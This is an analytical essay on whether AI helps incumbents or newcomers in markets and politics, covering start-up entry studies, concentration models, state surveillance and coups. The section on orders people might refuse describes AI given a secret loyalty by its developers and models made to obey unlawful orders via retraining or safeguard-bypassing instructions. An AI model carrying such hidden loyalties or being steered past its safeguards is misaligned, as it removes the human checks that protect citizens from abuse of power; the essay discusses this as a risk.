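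A search engine that lives on advertising seems even more exposed, since people who get a direct answer have less reason to click on anything. Google still put AI answers at the top of its search pages. In the third quarter of 2025, its parent company, Alphabet, reported $56.6 billion in revenue from search and related services, up from $49.4 billion a year earlier. It is unclear from these results how much of the 15 percent rise came from AI, or what Google would have earned if chatbots didn't exist. But Google's case shows that an incumbent can keep growing, at least for a time, after changing its main product in a way that seems to threaten its income.

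Quarterly revenue at Chegg, an American company that sells homework help by subscription, fell 43 percent, from $136.6 million to $77.7 million. In October 2025 the company announced that it would cut 388 jobs, about 45 percent of its staff, and blamed AI and a fall in visitors from Google.

Chegg's decline partly fits Christensen's theory. Early chatbots made more mistakes than Chegg's human experts, but they were free or cheap, and they improved. Unlike an incumbent that ignores a new technology, Chegg responded early, announcing a study assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. Adopting AI didn't stop the decline, because students could get the same kind of help elsewhere for free.

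OpenAI was young but already had Microsoft's backing, so Chegg did not simply lose to a small group. In February 2025 Chegg also sued Google, claiming that the AI summaries on Google's search pages kept students from visiting Chegg's site. If that is right, a much larger incumbent caused part of the damage. AI can destroy an established company's business model and leave power more concentrated than before.

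### Copying, buying and separating

An incumbent that has waited too long can try to copy the newcomer. This works well when the incumbent owns the complementary assets, as General Electric did when it copied EMI's scanner. But matching the newcomer's price is harder than copying its product. The law firm can subscribe to the start-up's AI tool today, but it will still lose $2,500 a contract if it charges what the start-up charges.

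*Disruptive Timing* models an entrant that decides when to enter and an incumbent that decides whether and when to switch technologies. By entering early or by waiting, the entrant can sometimes delay or prevent the incumbent's response.

Buying the newcomer is often more attractive than copying it. In the patent example, the newcomer would earn $50 million a year on its own, and keeping the monopoly is worth $80 million a year to the incumbent, so any price between those figures leaves both better off. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that if patents can be sold, an incumbent that is bad at research doesn't need to outspend a more efficient newcomer, because it can buy the patent after the newcomer wins the race.

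In 2023, Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research to law firms, paid $650 million in cash for Casetext, a company of roughly 100 people that had built a legal assistant on GPT-4. Casetext's owners did extremely well, but the product now belongs to one of the largest companies in its market. A small group that threatens an incumbent can make money by selling to it. That may be all the founders wanted, and the hope of a sale may encourage other people to start companies. Shapiro notes that large firms can also speed up the spread of an invention by acquiring the start-up behind it, but such a sale leaves the incumbent's position at least as strong as before.

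Buying newcomers becomes less useful as they multiply. An incumbent that stands to lose $80 million a year can afford one start-up at $50 million, but not two. Competition authorities may also block the purchase. A movement or an opposition party usually can't sell itself, because its supporters are free to leave.

Christensen advised incumbents to set up a semi-autonomous unit that can compete for the new market without needing the old business's permission. Igami's simulation without cannibalization shows how much this might achieve. It splits each incumbent into an old business and a new venture that act as completely independent firms, and the delay falls by about half. A real unit still has a parent whose owners lose money when the unit takes customers from the old business. The parent would have to promise not to interfere, and Williamson thought nobody could enforce that kind of promise.

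Responding to disruption can also be a mistake. King recounts that Kodak, the film company, took Christensen's advice on digital photography and for a time held 28 percent of the North American digital camera market. But digital cameras had thin profit margins and brought in no regular film sales, and Kodak eventually filed for bankruptcy. Its Japanese competitor Fujifilm also made some digital cameras, but it put more effort into applying its knowledge of chemicals to other products, such as coatings for flat screens, and it prospered. A law firm might likewise do better to move into courtroom work than to fight start-ups for $1,500 contracts. The start-ups would then win that market without weakening the firm much.

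### Agencies and constituencies

A state as a whole has little revenue to cannibalize when it introduces something new, because people have to pay their taxes whatever software the tax office uses. But its agencies may have a lot to lose. Suppose a benefits agency spends $400 million a year and could do the same work with AI for $250 million. If the treasury takes the saving, the head of the agency gives up more than a third of the budget and gets nothing in return. Letting the agency keep part of the saving would give its head some reason to make the change.

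Henderson and Clark's argument fits governments better than Arrow's. Someone who loses a job may have to deal with separate offices for tax, housing and benefits, and each office can add a chatbot to its own forms. A single service that handled all three would need shared records and a rule about who answers for mistakes. None of the offices has the authority to create such a service, and each might lose staff if one were created.

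A state's constituencies can hold it back much as a company's best customers can. In 2024 the IRS, the American tax agency, began offering Direct File, a free online service for filing tax returns. Nearly 300,000 people used it in 2025. Companies that sell tax software had lobbied against it for years, and the IRS dropped it for the 2026 season. Officials cited its cost and low take-up, so it is hard to say how much the lobbying mattered. Direct File didn't depend on AI, but an AI adviser that prepared everyone's return for free would threaten the same companies.

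Governments have also found ways to bind themselves. Members of the United States Congress used to protect military bases in their own districts, even when the armed forces no longer needed them. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up a list of bases to close, and the list took effect unless Congress rejected all of it, so members could not remove individual bases. A legislature could use the same method to merge offices that AI had made redundant.

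The threat of a newcomer puts less pressure on a state than on a company to move quickly. Chegg's customers could leave within a month, but citizens who dislike their tax office can't send their taxes to another one, and voters may have to wait years for the next election. A state can also ban a newcomer's product if its courts and voters will accept that, while a company has to persuade a government to do it.

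## New firms and market shares

If AI favours small firms over incumbents, more people should start firms, and those firms should eventually take sales from older ones. Governments count new firms every month, but market shares change over years and are harder to observe, so most of the evidence so far is about the number of new firms.

A group of new firms has a market share of

share = (entrants × survival rate × average sales of survivors) / total sales

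Suppose 100 firms enter a market worth $1 billion a year. Half of them are still trading after five years, with average sales of $1 million, so together they have 5 percent of the market. Now suppose AI doubles the number of entrants to 200. Only 30 percent survive, because they compete with one another, and the 60 survivors are smaller, with average sales of $800,000. Their combined share is 4.8 percent. If incumbents have meanwhile used AI to expand the market to $1.2 billion, it is only 4 percent. AI might instead raise survival and growth along with entry, in which case the new firms' share would more than double.

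### More firms, mostly small ones

Americans filed a record 3.23 million applications to start a business in the first half of 2026, 12.1 percent more than a year earlier, according to Business Report's *America's startup boom is real, but it's not creating as many jobs*. By November the monthly total had been above 500,000 for seven months in a row (Duprey 2026, *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*). But an application is only a request for a tax number, and the Census Bureau expects just 5.7 percent of those from the first half of the year to lead to a business with a payroll within a year.

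Signs of future hiring are mixed. The bureau projects 14.9 percent more new employers from the 2026 applications than from the 2025 ones, but applications that gave a date for paying wages fell by 18.6 percent. A firm can still compete without employees, as Medvi nearly showed with a staff of two. But most new entrepreneurs prefer to stay small.

A count of new firms also gives a side business the same weight as a future giant. *AI can create startups, just not good ones* (2026), an opinion column in The Korea Times, cites economists Jorge Guzman and Scott Stern's study of 28 million American business registrations. Only 0.07 percent of the firms reached a stock market listing or a meaningful acquisition within six years. More than a third of these came from the 1 percent of firms that looked most promising on the day they registered. At those rates, 10,000 extra firms would produce more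 than 230 successes if they came from the top 1 percent, but fewer than five if they came from the rest.

The American totals can't show whether AI caused the increase. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate AI's effect in China, using records of more than 12 million companies registered from 2021 to 2024. They divided the country into cells of about five square kilometres and classed a cell as high-AI if anyone there had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019. Then they compared registrations in high-AI and low-AI cells of the same city, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A recession or a new subsidy that affected the whole city would change registrations in both kinds of cell, so it shouldn't distort the comparison.

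After ChatGPT's release, high-AI cells gained about five more new firms per quarter than low-AI cells. That adds up to roughly 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6 percent of all new firms in China. The whole increase came from firms with less than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) of registered capital, and fewer firms entered above that level. Entry rose most in fields such as retail, business services and online platforms, and fell slightly in construction and manufacturing. The new firms had fewer shareholders and smaller founding teams, and more of their founders were starting a business for the first time. Even experienced founders started smaller firms than before.

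When Cai and colleagues repeated the analysis using other kinds of patents instead of AI patents, the effect largely disappeared. This makes it less likely that the original result just reflected growth in innovative neighbourhoods. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so much of the effect presumably came from Chinese models released later.

The finding about size is less certain than the finding about entry. Registered capital is the amount that owners promise to put into a company, and a Chinese law that took effect in July 2024 requires most owners to pay it within five years. This gave founders a reason to promise less, regardless of AI. It may explain part of the rise in small firms' share of registrations, which The Korea Times reports went from 33.8 percent before ChatGPT to 51.4 percent afterwards. The law is a smaller problem for comparisons within a city, unless founders in high-AI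 cells had tended to promise larger sums.

The fall in large entrants doesn't show that established large firms lost anything, because a founder who would once have raised 2 million yuan may now need only 500,000 to start the same business. Cai and colleagues call generative AI a "pro-competitive force", but they counted registrations and didn't measure sales. Their data also ended when the oldest firms founded after ChatGPT's release were barely two years old, which was too soon to know whether those firms would last.

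Studies of the United States also find more entry and smaller entrants. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, ranked industries by how often people used Anthropic's Claude for the kinds of work those industries do. After ChatGPT's release, the high-ranking industries had 20 percent more start-up formation relative to the others. Many of the additional firms were in places with little venture capital, the money that specialized investors put into young companies. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, found a smaller increase, 6 percent, in the markets most exposed to AI. Part of the difference may be because they counted only start-ups that might attract venture capital, whereas Bena and colleagues also used records of ordinary businesses.

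Gupta and colleagues found that average start-up size fell by 4 percent in the exposed markets. With 6 percent more firms that are on average 4 percent smaller, total employment would rise by only about 2 percent, which fits their finding that total start-up employment hardly changed. Bena and colleagues found that employment in the youngest firms in exposed industries was 7 percent higher. Neither study's employment figures measure market share, because a firm that uses AI well may sell more with fewer staff.

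### Growth without more staff

Start-ups founded before ChatGPT's release give some evidence on growth. Gupta and colleagues followed 94,789 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021, which had 11 employees on average. They used the occupations of each firm's staff just before ChatGPT's release to estimate how much of its work AI could do. A start-up whose work was entirely exposed to AI cut its staff by 8 percent relative to one with no exposure. Average exposure was about 31 percent, which implies a cut of about 2.5 percent at the average start-up.

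Start-ups more exposed to AI became 20 percent more likely to have sales in the top quarter and 21 percent more likely to receive venture capital. Their code contributions on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share software, rose 64 percent. That figure probably overstates the gain in useful output, since AI makes code easy to produce and customers don't pay based on the amount of code. The sales result is more relevant, although Gupta and colleagues could match only 45 percent of the start-ups to sales records.

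These start-ups did better than other start-ups, but incumbents may have grown just as fast. Being first with a new product doesn't guarantee an advantage over incumbents either. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) found that, among firms that collaborated equally on AI research, young firms were more likely than older ones to introduce a device with AI, but start-ups got no additional productivity from it.

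Larger teams may also continue to achieve the best outcomes. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, examined more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where users vote on new products. After ChatGPT's release, launches rose sharply, especially by solo founders. But solo founders' share of the top ranks didn't grow, and teams continued to dominate those ranks.

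Product Hunt rankings measure relative success, because only ten products can be in the top ten. Suppose 100 solo founders and 100 teams launch products in a month, and solo founders take two of the top ten places. If 300 solo founders launch the next month and still take two places, each one's chance of reaching the top ten falls from 2 percent to 0.7 percent. All 300 may still have better products than they could have made without AI. Votes are only a rough guide to commercial success, though, and a solo founder with 500 paying customers may not care about the ranking.

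### The same AI, different results

In early 2026, Kim, Kim and Koning's *Mapping AI into Production* reported an experiment that gave 515 high-growth start-ups around the world the same access to AI. All received credits to pay for AI, access to leading models and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. The researchers randomly assigned some firms to see case studies of companies that had reorganized their production, teams and business models around AI. The others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

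The firms that saw the case studies found 44 percent more uses for AI than the other group, mainly in product development and strategy. They completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5 percent less outside capital, but their demand for labour didn't change. One firm used AI to classify work, check compliance and price bids without hiring technical staff, and went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme.

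The gains in revenue varied widely around the average and were largest among the top tenth of firms. Suppose 90 of 100 firms earn $1,000 and ten earn $91,000, for an average of $10,000. If the case studies raise the ten leaders to $181,000 and have no effect on the other 90, the average becomes $19,000, or 1.9 times as much. The real effect was probably less extreme, but a typical start-up is unlikely to double its revenue by reading case studies of other firms.

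Both groups had access to AI, so lack of access was not what held these firms back. An earlier experiment with small businesses in Kenya, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, suggests the same. The Korea Times column reports that they offered an AI business adviser to 640 entrepreneurs over WhatsApp for five months and found no average effect on revenue or profit. The stronger entrepreneurs did better and the struggling ones did worse, although both asked similar questions. The adviser used GPT-4, and today's models are far better, but entrepreneurs still benefit from better advice only if they can judge it and act on it.

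Neither experiment included incumbents. A large company can read the same case studies, so knowledge of where to use AI may not stay scarce for long. But it may need much longer to reorganize, as AT&T did. Kim, Kim and Koning could test this by giving the case studies to divisions of large companies as well as to start-ups and comparing what each group changed.

*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) studies American start-ups with venture capital and graduates of Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises new companies. Firms built around AI from the beginning were 25 percent smaller than other start-ups of the same age and industry, and their share of engineers was 13 percent larger. Their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15 percent lower, but their valuations were comparable.

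If a firm has the same valuation as another but 25 percent fewer employees, it is worth about 33 percent more per employee. Its total value is no higher, though, and a rival has to compete with the whole firm. Valuations also reflect investors' expectations, and investors have been very enthusiastic about AI. If they overpaid for such firms, part of the difference in value per employee comes from that overpricing.

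AI-native startups tend to hire senior people with elite educations who live in Silicon Valley, according to The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds*. This can be consistent with Bena and colleagues' finding that new firms are spreading to places with little venture capital, because Kim and Koning studied firms that had already won over investors. Starting a firm may have become easier in many places while the firms with the most backing still recruit from a narrow group.

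### Why large firms may gain first

As AI spreads, the market share of large firms may rise at first and then fall. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a draft paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, presents a model with this result.

Firms in the model differ in productivity. Each can produce with ordinary labour alone, or pay a fixed cost and use AI, workers with AI skills and ordinary labour together. The fixed cost covers things like retraining staff and restructuring production. A firm adopts AI if

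profit with AI − fixed cost > profit without AI

Adopting AI costs more for more productive firms, but they adopt first because they can spread the cost over much more output. They are also the largest firms.

When AI becomes cheaper or better, the large firms that already use it can produce at lower cost and gain market share. Firooz and colleagues call this the AI-usage channel. The change also leads some smaller firms to pay the fixed cost of adopting AI, and they take share from the large ones, which is the AI-adoption channel. Whether the large firms gain or lose share overall depends on which effect is stronger.

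In a simplified example with invented numbers, one large firm sells $400 million a year, four medium firms sell $100 million each, and 20 small firms sell $10 million each. AI raises the sales of every firm that adopts it by the same percentage, and ten cents of each extra dollar of sales is profit. Adoption costs every firm the same amount.

| Yearly cost of adopting AI | Increase in users' sales | Who adopts | Large firm's market share |
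|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | Nobody | 40.0% |
| $6 million | 25% | The large firm | 45.5% |
| $6 million | 50% | The large firm | 50.0% |
| $4 million | 50% | The large and medium firms | 42.9% |
| $400,000 | 50% | Everyone | 40.0% |

The large firm's share peaks when AI has improved but nobody else can justify the cost. Once everyone adopts, its share returns to 40 percent. The smaller firms regain the share they lost but end up with no more than they had before AI existed, because AI raised everyone's sales by the same proportion. A fall in concentration from its peak therefore doesn't mean that small firms have gained share overall.

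Firooz and colleagues fitted their model to American data and measured concentration by the share of sales that goes to the largest 10 percent of firms. In the model, that share peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI. In the Census Bureau survey for November 2025 to January 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI, so Firooz and colleagues conclude that the United States has passed the peak and that further adoption should reduce concentration.

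Firooz and colleagues' fitted model has an adoption rate of 15.2 percent, not 18, which puts the economy almost exactly at the peak. The fixed cost and the productivity of AI producers determine how far adoption has gone. The position of the peak also depends on how much firms differ in productivity, how important AI is in production, how easily it replaces ordinary labour, and how strongly customers respond to prices. The researchers chose some of these values to match facts such as the share of workers employed by AI users, and took others from earlier research. A modest change in one of these values could put the peak on the other side of current adoption.

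The definition of adoption also matters, since the Census survey includes even the lightest users. If market shares shift only when companies rebuild their operations around AI, the relevant adoption rate could still be far below 15 percent. Taken literally, the 69 percent in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues would put the economy far beyond the peak.

Adoption may not keep getting cheaper. The OECD estimates that the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. But its *Artificial Intelligence markets* warns that AI agents use so many more tokens per task that the effective cost of using AI could rise. Agents also need access to a firm's systems, which creates security risks that the firm has to manage. If each new kind of AI comes with a new fixed cost, large firms could repeatedly gain share before smaller ones catch up. Larger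 firms already use advanced digital technology more, and *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) found that their mix of industries doesn't explain the gap.

The model leaves out new firms like those in Cai and colleagues' registration records. Its number of goods-producing firms is fixed, so "entry" means that an existing firm starts using AI. No firm goes bankrupt while the large firms are ahead, but a real small firm that loses a fifth of its customers during those years may close or be sold before AI becomes cheap enough to help it. Firooz and colleagues compare economies at different levels of adoption and leave the transition between them to future work.

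They also tested whether the extra data that large firms produce, a complementary asset, would stop those firms' share from falling. Concentration still rose and then fell when the model included this advantage.

### Concentration and profit margins

Data from American industries partly support the model. Firooz and colleagues measured how much the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills grew in each industry. In industries where this share grew by one standard deviation more, the top firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more from 2010 to 2018. From 2019 to 2025, the difference was only 0.1 points, with a margin of error of between two and three points.

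The link between AI and concentration seems to have disappeared, but it hasn't reversed. That fits an economy near the peak better than one well past it. These are only correlations, though, and the sales figures cover only publicly listed companies. If a listed company loses customers to a private start-up, the industry total leaves out the start-up's sales, so the data can miss the change that matters most here.

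Large firms can also lose market share and remain very profitable. In the model, larger firms can charge higher markups over the cost of producing one more unit because their customers are less sensitive to price. With the values Firooz and colleagues use, a firm of average size charges about 16 percent above that cost, while one with four times the output charges about 24 percent.

When better AI drives adoption, the average markup in the model keeps rising even after concentration starts to fall, because firms that use AI keep part of the savings. When a lower fixed cost drives adoption, the average markup rises and then falls, much as concentration does. In the American data, markups grew faster in industries that hired more for AI skills, by about 5 percent in the first period and 4 percent in the second for each standard deviation of such hiring. Firooz and colleagues infer that cheaper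 and better AI has mattered more so far than lower costs of adopting it.

In *Competition in the age of AI*, an OECD working paper, Calligaris and colleagues (2026) distinguish firms that use AI from firms that develop it. They found no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted AI other than generative AI. For generative AI, their evidence is only descriptive and suggests opportunities for small firms as well as advantages for firms that are already capable. Patenting AI, however, was associated with faster growth in markups, particularly in information technology, and sales were more concentrated where AI innovation was more concentrated.

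If both findings hold for newer AI, most incumbents won't gain market power just by subscribing to it, but companies that own the technology may. Calligaris and colleagues also found that large incumbents often buy AI start-ups, whose sales then add to the incumbents' market share.

### Following new firms for five years

Tax records could show whether new firms are gaining on incumbents, because they include private companies and record sales. Researchers could add up the 2028 sales of all firms founded in 2023 and calculate their share of each market at age five. They could then compare this with the share that earlier groups had at the same age. They would need several earlier groups because some, such as firms founded in 2015, turned five during the pandemic. If AI helps new firms against incumbents, the 2023 group should have a larger share than the earlier groups did, and the difference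 should be greatest in industries where AI can do much of the work.

Researchers would also need to know why firms disappear from the records. Suppose firms founded in 2023 build up 6 percent of a market by 2028, but incumbents have bought the firms that make a third of those sales, leaving independent new firms with only 4 percent. If a single company accounts for three of those four percentage points, the market has gained a strong new competitor, but small firms in general may be no better off. A closed firm isn't always a failure, since its founder may have made a good living for three years and then taken a job.

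Sales shares alone wouldn't distinguish a lasting gain by new firms from a head start. That would also require yearly records of how intensively incumbents used AI, not just whether they used it. If new firms gain share until incumbents have reorganized and then lose it again, their main advantage was the incumbents' slow adoption. If new firms keep their gains against incumbents that use AI just as well, the assumption that incumbents gain at least proportionally is wrong for that market.

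## States against movements and armed groups

A government that is losing ground to a protest movement has options besides winning people back, unlike a company that is losing customers to a new firm. It can raise taxes to pay for more police, order a phone company to hand over the organizers' messages, arrest the organizers, or pass a law against their next march. The movement can subscribe to the same AI as the government, but it can't acquire any of these powers.

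Changing the rules of a contest can cancel a gain from AI. In the earlier example of a contest in which each side chooses its effort, AI cut the weaker side's cost per unit of effort from 4 to 1 and the stronger side's from 1 to 0.5, which raised the weaker side's chance of winning from 20 to 33 percent. Suppose the weaker side is a movement and the stronger side is a government. If the government demands a permit, insurance and a registered organizer for every demonstration, and this triples the movement's cost to 3, the movement's chance falls to 14 percent. That is lower than its chance before AI, even though its cost is still below the original 4.

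Many states can't do this freely. A court may strike down the permit rule, and a government that controls little beyond its capital can't collect taxes or make arrests elsewhere. Every state also needs people to carry out its orders. AI that makes cognitive work cheaper could therefore strengthen a state by making it affordable to monitor many people and by reducing its reliance on officials and soldiers who might refuse orders.

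### Monitoring a whole population

Suppose a government can already collect the messages and calls of its 50 million citizens, and an officer needs an hour to review one citizen's messages and calls from a single day. Reviewing everyone's would take 6.25 million officers on eight-hour shifts, who would cost $125 billion a year at $20,000 each. If a citizen's daily messages and calls come to 7,000 tokens, an AI model that processes a million tokens for $1 could review everyone's for about $128 million a year, roughly a thousandth as much.

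An AI that reads everything can still flag many of the wrong people, though. Suppose 5,000 people in a country of 50 million organize protests, and the AI flags 99 percent of them and 1 percent of everybody else. It flags 4,950 organizers and about 500,000 other people, so only about one flagged person in 100 is an organizer. The government could have a better model check each flagged person for another $100, which would cost about $50 million in total. It could also skip the check and harass everyone flagged, but that might turn some innocent people into protesters.

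A movement can use the same model as the government to read messages, but it can't compel a phone company to hand over the interior minister's. The government gains more from the model because it has the data and the police to act on the results. Encryption can deny the government some of that data, unless it bans encryption or seizes people's phones.

Some evidence suggests that an earlier kind of AI has helped a state in this way. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used a database of news reports to count 9,267 protests, public demands and threats of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. They matched these to purchases of facial-recognition AI by police and other security agencies in each prefecture, an administrative area below the province.

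Local unrest led to more purchases. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests that officials were mainly reacting to it.

It is harder to establish whether the purchases then reduced protest. The police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest on a given day. They used 18 weather measures and whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China to predict how much unrest each prefecture would have. Then they checked whether weather that favoured protest produced less unrest where the police had already bought more AI.

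An increase of one standard deviation in AI cut the effect of favourable weather by about a quarter, and AI bought together with high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone had no such effect. The estimate for AI is imprecise, and a 95 percent range calculated here from the published standard error runs from almost nothing to about half.

Facial recognition bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest. This makes it less likely that the result arose only because well-run prefectures bought more technology and also had fewer protests. But the police chose where to buy AI, so some other difference between prefectures could explain part of the result. News reports also miss some unrest, although the pattern was similar for protests, demands and threats, which Chinese censors may treat differently. Beraja and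 colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

Facial recognition is of little use to a movement without cameras, identity records or police, so the study doesn't test what happens when both sides have the same AI. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, called for a system covering at least 30 million people. State spending also improved the technology. Within two years of winning a first security contract in an area with recent unrest, firms had produced about 49 percent more software, including products for commercial customers. A movement doesn't have the money to develop an industry this way and later buy better tools from it.

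### Newcomers on Twitter

People argued for years about whether the internet equalized political competition or reproduced existing strength. Under what political scientists call the equalization hypothesis, cheap publicity helps candidates whom newspapers ignore. Under the normalization hypothesis, established politicians also go online, with more staff and familiar names, and get most of the attention there too.

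Petrova, Sen and Yildirim (2021), in *Social Media and Political Contributions*, found evidence for equalization in campaigns for the United States Congress. They studied 1,834 politicians who opened Twitter accounts between 2009 and 2014 and compared each politician's weekly donations just before and just after joining. Because a candidate who joins Twitter may also be starting to campaign harder in other ways, which would raise donations anyway, they compared the rise in donations in states where many people used Twitter with the rise in states where few did.

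Over a campaign, this difference came to between 1 and 3.1 percent for politicians who had never been elected to Congress, and was negligible for experienced politicians. The extra money came from new donors, mostly in the candidate's own state, and the gain was larger for House candidates than for Senate candidates, who tend to be better known. This fits the explanation that people learned through Twitter about candidates they hadn't heard of. Advertising, campaign spending and press coverage didn't jump at the same time, so they probably don't explain the result.

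The gain was small compared with the incumbents' advantage. Suppose a newcomer raises $500,000 and an incumbent raises $2 million. An increase of 3.1 percent brings the newcomer another $15,500, raising the total from 25 percent of the incumbent's to 25.8 percent. Earlier research that Petrova and colleagues cite found that incumbents won re-election around 90 percent of the time. Their own study measured donations, so it can't show whether joining Twitter won anyone a seat.

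Both studies can be right, because each technology gave one side something it lacked and did little for the other. New candidates needed publicity, which experienced ones already had, while the Chinese police needed a cheap way to pick out faces in a crowd. The rules also differed, since a member of Congress can't send the police after people who donate to a challenger. The internet's effect on protest has varied too. Beraja and colleagues cite research from a range of countries in which social media helped protest movements and populist parties.

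Neither study is about today's language models. Twitter gave unknown candidates an audience, whereas a language model can write their posts but can't make anyone read them. Facial recognition only identifies people, but a language model could read messages, summarize informers' reports and draft arrest warrants. That could make it more useful to the police than facial recognition was, but no comparable study has shown this yet.

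### Orders that people might refuse

Movements have often won because people working for the government disobeyed it. In 1986 Ferdinand Marcos lost power in the Philippines after part of the army turned against him and other soldiers refused to fire on the crowds protecting the rebels. The protesters could not have defeated the army in battle. If a government can replace its soldiers with machines, a movement loses this advantage, even if the movement's AI has improved as much as the government's.

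Suppose a president who wants to cancel an election needs ten officials and commanders to cooperate, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of cooperating. The chance that all ten cooperate is 35 percent. If AI can do the work of seven of them, the chance rises to 73 percent. Real officials watch one another, so one refusal can cause several more. Replacing the people most likely to refuse first could therefore matter more than how many are replaced.

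*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people who seize power have always needed others' help, and that advanced AI could remove this need. A head of state could deploy military and government AI that is openly loyal to them instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty that survives when a government or army adopts them. A few people could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack on a scale nobody else can match.

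The small group that Davidson and colleagues fear is already near the top of a state or an AI company. It has few members but controls an organization with enormous resources, so its success would not be evidence about the prospects of a protest movement or a three-person firm. In this case, AI would strengthen leaders against the people who work for them, and thereby against everybody else. The control loss that makes a ministry inefficient also lets its officials delay an unlawful order.

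Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* applies the argument to powers that only governments have, such as military force, surveillance and criminal punishment. It warns that as AI replaces people in these fields, nobody will be left to refuse or slow down an anti-democratic order. Companies that supply the AI may not notice abuse, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that political institutions with rigid schedules may fall behind when technology speeds up. A leader with fast AI might then act several times before a court holds its first hearing.

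One reply is that AI can refuse orders too, if its developers train it to obey the law and report attempts to subvert it. A million copies that all refuse would be harder to bribe or frighten than a million soldiers. But copies of one model also share its weaknesses. An army usually contains some people who will disobey a criminal order, whereas anyone who can retrain the model or find an instruction that gets past its safeguards can make every copy obey at once.

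Armies still need soldiers, and AI replacing them on a large scale is a forecast. The closest to direct evidence comes from the Chinese police. A year after a department bought facial-recognition AI, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of the new ones had desk jobs instead of patrol duties. This shows some substitution of AI for officers, but officers still had to make the arrests.

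A government that replaces its staff with AI may come to depend on its suppliers. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors had worked on 72 percent of the AI uses in full operation at American federal agencies, counting only uses with details of who developed them. A contractor can refuse a job, and a few large suppliers might resist more effectively than thousands of separate clerks. However, the government can switch suppliers or use its legal powers to compel them.

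### Cheap weapons and costly reorganization

Unlike protest movements, which need soldiers to disobey orders, armed groups need weapons and methods that work against a much larger force. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that who adopts a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organization has to change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory.

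| | Little organizational change | A lot of organizational change |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Almost anyone can adopt it | Favours new and flexible organizations (suicide bombing) |
| **High cost** | Favours rich states (nuclear weapons) | Very few can adopt it (aircraft carriers) |

Suicide bombing is cheap, but a group that adopts it has to recruit and train people differently. Horowitz found that younger groups adopted it more readily than older ones with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA. He treats an organization's age as one sign of how hard change will be, along with how much it experiments and how narrowly it defines its main task. An expensive innovation that fits existing routines tends to preserve the lead of the strongest states. An innovation that disrupts those routines gives weaker rivals a chance to catch up, for much the same reasons that old factories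 lost more than young ones when they adopted AI.

Audrey Kurth Cronin's *Power to the People* (2020) distinguishes closed technologies, which states develop and control, from open ones, which spread through commerce. Dynamite was an open technology. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867, and builders and miners bought it widely, so anarchists could get it too. Cronin finds that violent groups choose technologies that are cheap, easy to use, carry and hide, and useful for many purposes. They seldom use the most advanced technologies, and they often combine ordinary products in unexpected ways.

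Open technologies have helped armed groups do harm more than they have helped them take power. Russian revolutionaries who had taken up dynamite killed Tsar Alexander II with bombs in 1881. His son responded by giving the police wider powers, and the dynasty lasted until 1917.

AI fits Cronin's description well in some respects. A subscription is cheap, the same model can write propaganda or translate a drone manual, and an armed group can download an open-weight model if no company will accept the group as a customer. But a model is not itself a weapon. In January 2025 a soldier on leave blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. He shot himself just before the explosion, which left seven other people with minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and OpenAI said the answers drew on information already public. The chatbot may have saved him some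 time, but it didn't make him much more dangerous.

Cheap drones have changed more, because they let small groups threaten aircraft that used to be almost out of their reach. In August 2025, according to Colombian officials, an armed group used a drone to bring down a police helicopter, killing at least 12 officers. This case is evidence for Cronin's argument about open technology in general, but it doesn't show what AI adds.

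In June 2025, Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and launched them at air bases. It said that some continued under AI guidance after losing their signal. The drones cost very little compared with the bombers they hit, as Cronin would expect. But Ukraine is a state, and its security service spent about a year and a half preparing the operation. An armed group could buy 117 drones more easily than it could build an organization able to carry out such an attack, which is Horowitz's point.

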